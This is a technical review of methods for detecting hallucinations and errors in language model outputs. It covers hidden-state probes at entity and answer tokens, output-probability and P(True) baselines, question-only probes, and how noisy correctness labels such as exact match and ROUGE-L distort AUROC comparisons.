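Claim scores don't show which tokens are wrong, because the claims are reworded from the response. A probe that flags errors inside a long response needs labels on the original tokens. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) labels the tokens of entities such as names, dates and citations, which have clear boundaries.

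They first expanded LongFact into LongFact++, which is about ten times as large and has questions on specialised topics, biographies and landmark court cases, as well as requests for citations. Models answered these prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the entities in each response, searched the web and labelled each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". An entity had to be correct in its context, so a real person's name in the wrong place counted as an error. The researchers discarded any entity that didn't appear word for word in the response, in case Claude had invented it. They treated both "Not Supported" and "Insufficient Information" as hallucinated, so a lack of evidence again counted against the model.

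A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 84% of them. In a larger check, the researchers inserted 904 errors into 100 rewritten Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 729 of them, or 80.6%. It missed the rest because it hadn't picked them out as entities, and it never labelled an inserted error "Supported". It also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

Wrong flags matter more when most entities are correct. If 200 of every 1,000 entities were false, these rates would produce about 161 correct flags and 126 wrong ones. Obeso and colleagues expect natural errors to be harder to check than errors in text from Wikipedia.

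### Probes for long responses

The probe takes each token's hidden state from a layer about 95% of the way through the model and outputs a probability *p* that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity. An entity's score is the highest *p* among its tokens.

Training has to allow for the fact that an error may lie in only part of an entity. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, and a probe shouldn't have to give "born" a high score. The loss, which training minimises, therefore has two parts:

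loss = (1 − ω) × Σ wᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω × Σ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ in s)

Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is a penalty that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the label *y* (1 for hallucinated, 0 otherwise). The first sum runs over all tokens *i*, with a weight *w* of 10 inside entities and 1 elsewhere. This weighting keeps the many tokens outside entities from dominating the loss and limits the effect of errors that Claude missed. The second sum runs over the entities *s* and uses only the highest-scoring token in each. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and then focuses on the highest-scoring token in each entity.

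Obeso and colleagues also trained a version with LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights in the model's layers. Because the adapters change the hidden states that the probe reads, this version shows what a model can learn to detect. Only the linear probe tests for information already in the model's original hidden states.

The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. Token entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. For semantic entropy, the researchers sampled ten continuations (or ten full answers on TriviaQA and MATH), grouped them by meaning and measured how much they varied.

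| Test set | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes' lead is largest on long responses. The TriviaQA scores are probably inflated for every method, because the evaluation included only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, however, token entropy beat the linear probe on TriviaQA (0.94 to 0.92), and semantic entropy did slightly better than the probe on MATH.

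Easily collected labels from short questions could not replace long-form labels. Probes trained only on TriviaQA scored about 0.10 lower on LongFact than probes trained on long-form responses, no matter how many training examples they had. When probes were trained on long responses and tested on TriviaQA, the gap was less than 0.05.

A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 still makes many errors. On LongFact, at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of supported entities, the LoRA probe catches 72% of the hallucinated ones and the linear probe catches 65%. Obeso and colleagues also tried making the model stop and decline to answer whenever a token's score passed a threshold. On SimpleQA, this made the remaining answers more accurate, but a meaningful reduction in hallucinations also removed about half of the correct answers.

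Entity labels also don't fit some errors well. In "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", the academy is real, but the election may never have happened. Claude sometimes labelled the whole phrase in such cases. The median labelled entity was five tokens long, and a tenth were at least 13 tokens long.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) uses LongFact++ to train one probe to find the entities and another to judge them, with labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro and web search. Both probes use attention, so they can draw on the hidden states of several tokens. Their outputs then serve as a reward for training a model to hallucinate less. This avoids a web search for every claim but passes any errors in the probes on to the model.

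## Probing hidden states at the answer tokens

In a long response, a probe has to flag each doubtful name or date. A response to a single factual question usually contains one answer, so the probe only has to give one score. The main decision is then which token's hidden state to use.

Earlier researchers chose different tokens. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a classifier on hidden states to tell whether a complete statement was true or false. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. Many later studies used the last token of either the response or the prompt. Orgad and colleagues argued that the best tokens to probe are those of the answer itself.

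### Finding the answer tokens

They define the answer tokens as those that, if changed, would affect whether the answer is correct, such as "Hartford" in the Connecticut response. The definition ignores the text after the answer, presumably because a model that had written "New Haven" might have continued differently.

A program can't easily apply this definition, because it would have to try out replacements and judge each result. Orgad and colleagues use it to check extractions by hand. The extraction itself works as follows:

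1. If the possible answers are few and known in advance, as with the two professions in a Winobias sentence, find the answer with simple rules.
2. For open-ended questions, search the response for a reference answer. If one appears, its tokens are the answer tokens.
3. If none appears, give the question and the response to Mistral-7b-instruct and ask it to copy out the short answer, or to write "NO ANSWER" if there isn't one. The prompt includes solved examples.
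4. Check that the text it returns is a substring of the response. If not, ask again, up to five times in total.
5. Drop the question if this doesn't produce a valid answer.

The program then records four positions: the first and last answer tokens, the token just before the answer and the token just after it.

The researchers tested how well each of their four models could extract the answers from its own responses to 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B succeeded 99% of the time. The instruct versions, which were further trained to follow instructions, succeeded 96% and 95% of the time.

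### Could the extraction bias the probe?

On open-ended questions, a response labelled "correct" contains a reference answer, so the string search finds it. A response labelled "incorrect" usually doesn't, so the procedure uses Mistral to find the answer. Any systematic difference between the two methods is therefore almost perfectly correlated with the label.

Suppose a correct response contains "Hartford, Connecticut" and an incorrect one contains "New Haven, Connecticut". The string search extracts only "Hartford" from the first, but Mistral might copy out all of "New Haven, Connecticut" from the second. The last answer token would then be part of a city's name in the correct response and a state's name in the incorrect one. With enough such cases, a probe could score well by learning where the extracted text tends to end.

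Orgad and colleagues guard against one form of this problem by dropping responses with no valid answer. Nearly all of these responses are incorrect, so if the program had filled the gap with a default token, the probe could have learned to treat that token as a sign of error. The substring check also ensures that the probe gets a token the model generated. Even with both precautions, the two methods may choose different boundaries.

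Orgad and colleagues' results on Winobias suggest that answer boundaries don't explain most of the benefit. The same rules find correct and incorrect answers in that dataset, yet moving the probe from the last token of the response to the last answer token raised AUROC for all four models, from a range of 0.59–0.86 to 0.89–0.93. This is less certain on TriviaQA, where the improvement is often small enough for a modest bias to matter. Using a language model to extract every answer, correct or not, and then retraining the probe would test this. Orgad and colleagues say they used the string search to make their experiments more efficient, and the 1,000-question trial shows that it is feasible to extract answers without it.

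*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) avoids the problem in one specialised field, cybersecurity. Its questions ask for standard identifiers of cyberattack techniques or software weaknesses. The researchers average the hidden states over every identifier, right or wrong, that the model didn't copy from the prompt.

A comparison with a classifier that uses only the text would also help. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that, when models write their own answers, a classifier with just ten features of the visible text matches or beats hidden-state probes. Orgad and colleagues compare their probes with scores computed from the model's outputs, but that comparison would not show whether the probes rely on a cue in the wording.

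### Training the probe

The probe is a logistic regression on a single hidden state *h*:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *p* is the probability that the response is correct, *w* is the vector of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ turns the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. If the model's vectors have 4,096 numbers, training sets 4,097 values.

Training minimises a loss with two parts. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which trains a similar probe on the last token of a model's written reasoning, gives it in this form:

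loss = average of BCE(z, p) + ‖w‖² / 2C

BCE is the same penalty as in the entity probes of Obeso and colleagues, and *z* is the label, which is 1 for a correct response in Orgad and colleagues' data. The second term grows with the sum of the squared weights. It discourages large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns. This is a real risk when the probe has thousands of weights and only thousands of examples. A smaller *C* strengthens the second term. Orgad and colleagues used the default settings of scikit-learn, a standard Python library, and found that other settings made no significant difference.

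Their vector is the output of a layer's feed-forward block, not the running sum to which the layer adds that output. In preliminary tests, the running sum and the attention block's output worked about as well.

Most datasets have 10,000 training questions and 10,000 test questions. Winobias has about 1,500 of each, and the arithmetic dataset, Math, has about 2,000 for training and 650 for testing. For each random seed, the researchers set aside a fifth of the training questions for validation. They trained a probe at every layer for a given token position, kept the probe that did best on the validation questions, and measured its AUROC on the test questions. The labels come mostly from the order rule, which on TriviaQA amounts to checking whether the model's answer contains any of the listed aliases for the correct answer.

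### Where in the response the probe works best

The table shows AUROC for the two instruct models at four positions.

| Position | Mistral: TriviaQA | Mistral: Winobias | Mistral: Math | Llama 3: TriviaQA | Llama 3: Winobias | Llama 3: Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Last answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
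| Second-to-last token of the response | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

For Mistral on TriviaQA, a probe at the last token of the response does worse than one at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. In nearly all datasets and models, probes trained at each token have a high AUROC just after the prompt. AUROC then falls as the model writes, peaks at the answer and rises again somewhat at the end. Probes work best on layers in the middle of the model or later.

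Probes on the last answer token worked better than probes on the first. This makes sense for names of several tokens, because at "New" the answer could still be "New Haven" or "New London". Probes on the token after the answer did about as well as those on the last answer token, and slightly better for Mistral on TriviaQA (0.86). The hidden state of the token after the answer can draw on the whole answer through attention.

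The hidden state of every later token can in principle do the same, which may be why the benefit varies so much between models. On TriviaQA, moving from the last token of the response to the last answer token adds 0.14 for Mistral instruct (the often-quoted rise from 0.71 to 0.85), but only 0.05 for base Llama 3, 0.02 for Llama 3 instruct and 0.01 for base Mistral. The benefit on Math is more consistent, between 0.13 and 0.18 for all four models.

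Exceptions occur on other datasets too. For base Mistral on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, a probe at the end of the question scored 0.88, while a probe at the last answer token scored 0.84.

### Output probabilities as a detector

Simpler detectors, which need no training, use the probabilities or logits of the tokens the model generated. Orgad and colleagues tested the mean, minimum and maximum of each.

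Most tokens in a sentence have little to do with whether its answer is right. Suppose a model gives the answer "Hartford" a probability of 0.9, but gives "iconic" only 0.04 because many other adjectives could have followed "an". The minimum token probability is then 0.9 over the answer tokens and at most 0.04 over the whole response.

The next table compares detectors on TriviaQA. One of them, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct.

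| Detector | Mistral, base | Mistral, instruct | Llama 3, base | Llama 3, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest probability in the response | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Lowest probability among the answer tokens | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| P(True) | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| P(True), exact-answer version | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
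| Probe at the last answer token | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

For the base models, the lowest probability among the answer tokens does as well as the trained probe. The probe is better only for the instruct models, by 0.04 for Llama 3 and about 0.10 for Mistral. Orgad and colleagues write that their probe consistently outperforms all the baselines, but in their main results this is true only of the instruct models.

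Instruction training may make output probabilities a poorer guide to correctness. Kadavath and colleagues found that the probabilities of models trained further with human feedback matched their actual success rates poorly, although raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this. That isn't direct evidence for this explanation, because the finding concerns the size of the probabilities, while AUROC depends only on their order.

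The probe has a much clearer advantage on Winobias, where it scored at least 0.89 at the last answer token for every model, while no detector based on the model's output scored above 0.65. A model that follows a stereotype can choose the wrong profession with high probability, so its output doesn't indicate the error. The probe trains on labelled examples and can learn which kinds of sentence the model gets wrong. On Math, the best output-based scores were between 0.75 and 0.89, against 0.92 to 0.96 for the probe.

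### Asking the model: P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), which scores an answer that the model itself has sampled. The prompt contains the question and the proposed answer, followed by "Is the proposed answer: (A) True (B) False", and the score is the probability the model assigns to "(A)".

Their largest model had 52 billion parameters, and its answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than its answers in general. Self-evaluation usually improved with model size, but classifying their own samples was harder for models of every size than classifying samples from smaller models.

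Without solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. Adding examples improved its calibration more than its ability to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them helped significantly on short-answer tasks. For instance, if "Thomas Jefferson" appears twice among the sampled answers to a question about the third US president, that is some evidence against "James Monroe".

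Orgad and colleagues used the basic prompt on models with seven or eight billion parameters, so the low scores don't show how well P(True) can work with a larger model and a better prompt. On Winobias, Mistral instruct scored 0.45, which is worse than guessing. The exact-answer version lowered this to 0.40, although it helped on TriviaQA.

### Five types of error

A label for one response records whether it is correct, but not whether the model would give the same response again. To find out, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 responses per question at a temperature of 1. They chose 30 because the share of questions with at least one correct response stopped rising at about that number. They sorted the questions into five types and trained a separate probe to recognise each one. The probes use the hidden states of the single greedy response, so they must predict how the 30 samples vary without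 access to those samples.

| Type | What happens in the 30 samples | AUROC on TriviaQA, four models |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | At least half are refusals | 0.85–0.88 |
| Consistently correct | At least half are correct | 0.81–0.88 |
| Consistently incorrect | At least half give the same wrong answer | 0.59–0.67 |
| Two competing answers | A correct and a wrong answer each appear at least 5 times, and their counts differ by at most 5 | 0.61–0.68 |
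| Many answers | More than 10 different answers appear | 0.84–0.90 |

These types cover 96% of Mistral instruct's errors on TriviaQA, and a question can belong to more than one. When asked which town in south-east Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, Mistral answered "Caerleon" 29 times and gave the correct answer, "Blaenavon", once. When asked which letter appears in no US state's name, it answered "q" 15 times and "X" 15 times. When asked who wrote *The Kill List*, it gave more than 20 different answers, including the correct one, Frederick Forsyth.

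The probes do well on the types that reflect how sure the model is. When the model gives many different answers to a question, it is spreading its probability widely, and it computes those probabilities from the hidden state. A consistently wrong answer is harder to recognise, perhaps because its hidden state resembles that of a consistently right one. Asking the model again won't expose such an error either.

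Orgad and colleagues conclude that hidden states encode detailed information about errors, beyond whether a response is correct, but the evidence is weaker than the high scores suggest. A detector that measured only the model's uncertainty would probably also do well on "many answers" and "consistently correct", and poorly on the other two types of wrong answer. On Winobias, probes recognise consistently incorrect answers much better, with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90. But most Winobias questions have only two plausible answers, so "consistently incorrect" is nearly the opposite of "consistently correct", and a probe can recognise it by detecting little more than correctness.

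### Doing without extraction

In ordinary use, a detector has no reference answer to search for. A language model could extract the answer, but this adds a call for each response. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) suggests using the last token of the first sentence instead, because models often state the answer there. This also avoids the end of the response, which the paper reports is often repetitive or drifts to another subject. The shortcut will miss the answer if the model begins with a general remark.

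Other detectors learn which tokens to use. *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection* (2025) uses multiple-instance learning, which treats a response as a collection of tokens with a single label. During training, the method selects the tokens that look most like errors in each response, and the detector learns to distinguish those in incorrect responses from those in correct ones. GPT-4.1 labels whole responses as correct or incorrect, so nobody has to mark where the answer is.

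Combining many token positions becomes more useful as responses get longer. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tested detectors on LongFact++ responses with a median length of about 740 tokens, counting a response as hallucinated if at least 10% of its checked entities lacked support. Four detectors that combine many positions all beat three probes at fixed positions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best method took the highest score among the tokens. This result doesn't contradict Orgad and colleagues, because a response with dozens of names and dates has no single set of answer tokens.

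### Predicting correctness from the question alone

For Mistral instruct on TriviaQA, a probe at the end of the question, before the model starts answering, already achieves about three-quarters of the answer-token probe's advantage over guessing. Some researchers have studied this earlier signal on its own.

Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and used the share of correct ones as the target. If 20 were correct, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". Their 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864 on new TriviaQA questions. Because they adjusted the whole model during training, this result shows what a model can learn to predict rather than what its original hidden states contain.

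A model can also have a high success rate on a question without knowing the answer. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers in that range at random will be right about 75% of the time.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, left the model unchanged and used an even simpler probe than logistic regression. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question, then let the model answer at temperature zero and labelled the answer. Next they averaged the vectors for correctly answered questions, μ₁, and for incorrectly answered ones, μ₀. The probe measures how far a new vector lies along the line between these averages:

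w = μ₁ − μ₀

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖, where μ is the midpoint of μ₁ and μ₀

For example, if the vectors had only two numbers and the averages were (3, 1) for correct answers and (1, 1) for incorrect ones, w would be (2, 0) and the midpoint would be (2, 1). A question with the vector (2.5, 4) would lie 0.5 past the midpoint in the direction of w, slightly on the correct side. Its second number has no effect because the two averages have the same second number.

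This method needs little data. It worked well with 160 questions, and 2,560 were enough to match the results from the full set of 48,540. The researchers chose the layer with a separate set of 10,000 TriviaQA questions. AUROC was low in the early layers and levelled off around the middle of the model.

The researchers compared the probe with two classifiers that have no access to the model's hidden states. These take an embedding of the question, a vector computed by a separate OpenAI model, and learn to predict whether the tested model will answer correctly. One is a logistic regression, and the other uses boosted decision trees, which can capture more complex patterns. The researchers also asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. The table gives AUROC on TriviaQA.

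| Model | Probe | Question text, logistic regression | Question text, decision trees | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.804 | 0.852 | 0.896 | 0.502 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.580 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.758 | 0.807 | 0.847 | 0.643 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.735 | 0.790 | 0.834 | 0.619 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.796 | 0.846 | 0.898 | 0.570 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.734 | 0.789 | 0.846 | 0.515 |

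The decision trees beat the probe for all six models, so an AUROC of about 0.8 on TriviaQA is no evidence that a model can assess itself. Much of the signal could come from some questions being hard for any model. The trees are a more flexible kind of classifier, so their better results don't show that the question's text contains more information than the hidden state. The argument that the probe detects something more depends on other factual datasets, where the probe usually does better.

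To address the same concern, Kadavath and colleagues took two models of similar ability with different training data and checked whether each predicted its own success better than the other's. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own, but the researchers describe one of the effects as small.

### What question-only probes miss

If a model answers "Hartford" half the time and "New Haven" the other half, a question-only probe can at best predict that the model has a 50% chance of being right.

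The probe can also give a high score to an answer that is only slightly wrong. In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' data, one of Mistral's highest-scoring wrong answers put the birth of the writer A. A. Milne in 1892 instead of 1882. Low scores often went with the response "I don't know", which suggests that the probe partly measures the model's confidence. These responses counted as incorrect in training and testing, which probably made the task easier. Orgad and colleagues, by contrast, excluded refusals.

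The choice of questions strongly affects the score. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.953 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.923 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.890 for Gemma 4 31B, well above the figures for TriviaQA. But it compares questions classed as known with questions the model got wrong in all eight attempts, leaving out those in between. The signal doesn't seem to come from obvious features of the questions, since question length alone scored at most 0.58 and subject popularity at most 0.60.

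*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) sets a harder test by including the question's category in its strongest baselines, since category already separates easy groups of questions from hard ones. In small models, the hidden state added at most about three percentage points of accuracy over these baselines, which is within the variation between test runs. On obscure questions, it did 2.5 points worse than the best baseline. To explain this, the paper argues that a refusal is a decision the model computes, so its hidden states must encode it in some form, whereas correctness depends on the world and the model need not represent it.

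The approach also extends beyond factual questions. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicts whether a model's first attempt at a program will pass its tests. The probe scored 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. The labels come from running the programs, so string matching can't distort them. By contrast, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe, trained on trivia, scored between 0.50 and 0.60 on GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

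### Reading the hidden state partway through

A detector can also use hidden states from after the model starts writing. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) used the hidden state at the first token of the response, with GPT-4o labels for TriviaQA. For Qwen 2.5 7B, their best classifier of this kind was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 56.7% for always predicting the more common label. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 75.9% and 69.9%, and asking the model how confident it was in its answer did better than the classifier, at 78.9%.

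When a model reasons before answering, a detector performs better if it receives more of the response, though sometimes only slightly. *DRIFT* (2026) trained a detector on complete responses to MMLU-Pro questions. Its AUROC was 4.9 points higher when it received the full response than when it received only the first 5%.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined responses to logic questions after 48 tokens of reasoning, keeping only those that had not yet stated an answer. A probe on the hidden states predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.641 for a classifier based on the words in the prompt and those 48 tokens. Only 45 of the 412 responses were incorrect, so the size of the difference is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.03 to 0.21.

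## How labelling errors distort measured error detection

In the example of the five state capitals, one wrong label lowered a detector's AUROC from 1 to 0.83. Wrong labels can also raise an AUROC, depending on whether the labelling errors are related to the detector's scores.

### Errors unrelated to the detector

Suppose a share *a* of the "correct" labels and a share *b* of the "incorrect" labels are wrong, and let A be the AUROC the detector would have with perfect labels. Suppose also that mislabelled correct answers have the same score distribution as other correct answers, and likewise for incorrect answers. AUROC compares a random response labelled "correct" with a random response labelled "incorrect", and each pair falls into one of four cases.

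| Pair | How often | Chance that the response labelled "correct" scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels are right | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| Only the "correct" label is wrong | a(1 − b) | 0.5 |
| Only the "incorrect" label is wrong | (1 − a)b | 0.5 |
| Both labels are wrong | ab | 1 − A |

When only one label is wrong, the pair contains two correct answers or two incorrect ones, so either is equally likely to score higher. When both are wrong, the two responses have swapped places. Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives:

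measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(1 − a − b)

As long as *a* and *b* add up to less than 1, such errors only pull the score towards 0.5. They shrink every detector's advantage over guessing by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same, although sampling noise may hide a small gap between two detectors. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) derives the same four terms and reaches the same conclusion about rankings.

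*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer et al., 2025) gives a factor of 1 − 2*p* for labels that flip at random with probability *p*. This is the case where *a* and *b* both equal *p*, which requires half the answers to be correct. If only 10% of answers are correct and 10% of labels flip, half of the "correct" labels are wrong, and the factor is 0.49 instead of the 0.8 that 1 − 2*p* gives.

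### Two cases with exact match

When InstructGPT answered without examples, exact match accepted 12.6% of its answers, and the human judges in Kamalloo and colleagues' study accepted 71.4%. The judges' final lists kept all the original reference answers, so *a* is 0. This means 67% of the answers that exact match rejected were correct, so *b* is 0.67.

In Gekhman and colleagues' data on spouses, under 1% of the answers that exact match rejected were correct, so *b* is 0.009. The table applies the formula to both cases and to the LLM grader from the same study.

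| Labels | a | b | A perfect detector measures | A detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, InstructGPT | 0 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Exact match, spouses | 0 | 0.009 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| LLM grader, spouses | 0.037 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

Exact match labels four-fifths of the correct answers about spouses as wrong, but this barely changes the AUROC because those answers are a tiny part of the very large group labelled wrong. The grader recognises almost all the correct answers but lowers the AUROC slightly more, because the few wrong answers it accepts make up a larger share of the small group labelled correct. A labelling rule's recall is therefore a poor guide to how much it distorts the AUROC.

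The estimate for spouses is fairly robust, because a perfect detector would still score 0.99 even if another 1% of the rejected answers were correct. But it pools all the questions, whereas Gekhman and colleagues rank answers within each question. If most of the answers to one question are correct paraphrases, exact match badly distorts the result for that question, regardless of the pooled figure.

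Labelling errors by good graders also lower measured AUROC. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* compares labels from GPT-5 mini with human labels on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The two sets of labels agree on 95.3% of 1,853 answers. The grader was wrong on 4 of its 901 "correct" labels and 83 of its 952 "incorrect" ones, which gives a factor of 0.91. A detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 would have a measured AUROC of 0.86.

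### How wrong labels can raise a score

Suppose there are three short answers and three long ones, and two of each are correct. A detector that rates short answers as more likely to be correct, based only on length, has a true AUROC of 0.5 because length is unrelated to correctness here.

Now suppose the labelling rule marks every long answer "incorrect". It labels the two short correct answers "correct" and the other four "incorrect", which makes eight pairs. In six of them the answer labelled "incorrect" is long, so the detector's ranking matches the labels. The other two pairs are ties between short answers and count half each. The measured AUROC is therefore 7/8, or 0.875, even though the detector's scores contain no information about correctness.

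The formula fails here because the mislabelled answers are the ones the detector scores low. Santilli and colleagues show that the measured AUROC is too high when a rule tends to accept wrong answers that the detector rates as likely correct, or reject correct answers that the detector rates as likely wrong. If the rule's mistakes tend to contradict the detector's ratings instead, the measured AUROC is too low.

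Answer length can easily create such a link, because longer answers tend to get both lower probabilities and lower ROUGE-L scores. Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words might also create one, by lowering the model's confidence and the answer's overlap with the reference.

### ROUGE-L labels and response length

*The Illusion of Progress* measures the effect on detectors that need no training. The researchers collected answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD (without its passages). They labelled every answer twice, once using ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 and once using GPT-4o mini as a grader. They then computed each detector's AUROC against each set of labels.

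The table shows the results on NQ-Open when the prompt had no examples. Perplexity is the inverse of the length-normalised probability. EigenScore measures how much the hidden states differ between several sampled answers, and eRank measures how many dimensions the hidden states of an answer spread over. The method in the last row treats longer answers as more likely to be wrong.

| Detector | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, grader | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, grader |
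|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.778 | 0.742 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.816 | 0.686 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.825 | 0.632 |
| Response length | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.834 | 0.616 |

With ROUGE-L labels, token count outperforms every other detector in the table for both models. With the grader's labels, semantic entropy ranks first and token count falls to fourth or fifth.

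The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% drop in perplexity's score on Mistral's answers, calculated by dividing the difference of 0.268 by the lower score, 0.584. Relative to the original score of 0.852, the drop is 31%. Because guessing scores 0.5, it is more informative to compare perplexity's lead over guessing, which shrank by about three-quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084.

ROUGE-L accepted 7.8% of these Mistral answers and the grader accepted 39.0%, so the grader accepted at least 34% of the answers that ROUGE-L rejected. If these disagreements were unrelated to a detector's scores, the formula for unrelated errors shows that even a detector that reproduced the grader's labels perfectly would reach at most 0.83 when evaluated with ROUGE-L labels. All five detectors exceeded 0.83, so the disagreements were related to their scores.

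Some detectors score lower with ROUGE-L labels than with the grader's. On TriviaQA, perplexity's score for Llama rose from 0.733 with ROUGE-L labels to 0.789 with the grader's, and semantic entropy's rose from 0.769 to 0.832. The two sets of labels give closer results when answers have a uniform format. With five examples in the prompt, Llama's accuracy on NQ-Open was 28.1% according to ROUGE-L and 29.2% according to the grader, and perplexity's average AUROC over the three datasets was 0.78 with either set of labels.

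In another experiment, repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times without changing their content raised the AUROC with ROUGE-L labels on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964.

### How far to trust the grader

All these drops are differences between two imperfect sets of labels. To decide which set was better, three people judged 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions. They confirmed 73.6% of the hallucinations that the grader flagged, but only 40.1% of those that ROUGE-L flagged. Each method caught 95.7% of the real hallucinations. The paper's text describes ROUGE as precise but likely to miss hallucinations, but its results table shows the opposite.

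The researchers chose these 200 answers to include cases where the two methods disagreed, so the percentages aren't error rates for ordinary answers. Over all of Mistral's answers in this setting, the grader may also have rejected up to 66% of the answers that ROUGE-L rejected. The check supports preferring the grader, but it can't show how much of each drop comes from ROUGE-L's mistakes.

Santilli and colleagues provide independent support. They tested seven labelling methods with eight detectors, four models and four datasets, and collected four human judgments for each of 450 answers. Labels from LLM graders matched the human judgments most closely. Detectors based only on length did well with labels from word overlap or text similarity, but came last with labels from LLM graders.

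A grader's errors can also depend on answer length if it is prompted to treat anything not in the reference answer as a hallucination. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) tested this with 900 human-labelled answers from three small models. With such a prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected 144 of Mistral's 147 correct answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 rejected 28. When prompted to judge factual correctness instead, they rejected 40 and 24.

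Extra detail in the answers largely explains why so many correct ones were rejected. When Valjakka and colleagues removed it, the share of correct answers rejected under the first kind of prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. A detector that treats long answers as more likely to be wrong would therefore get an inflated score from these labels, much as it does from ROUGE-L's.

Lowering the ROUGE-L threshold doesn't solve the problem either. Valjakka and colleagues tuned it to agree with the human labels as well as possible and got values between 0.03 and 0.07. At those thresholds, ROUGE-L's errors were mostly of the opposite kind, with wrong answers accepted as correct.

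### Length as a real sign of error

Better labels remove only part of the signal from answer length. With the grader's labels and five examples in the prompt, the average length of ten sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, close to the 0.732 for semantic entropy. Wrong answers tended to be longer, perhaps because a model that starts with a mistake then elaborates on it. Santilli and colleagues found much less signal in length, but they asked for a single complete sentence, which probably made answers vary less in length.

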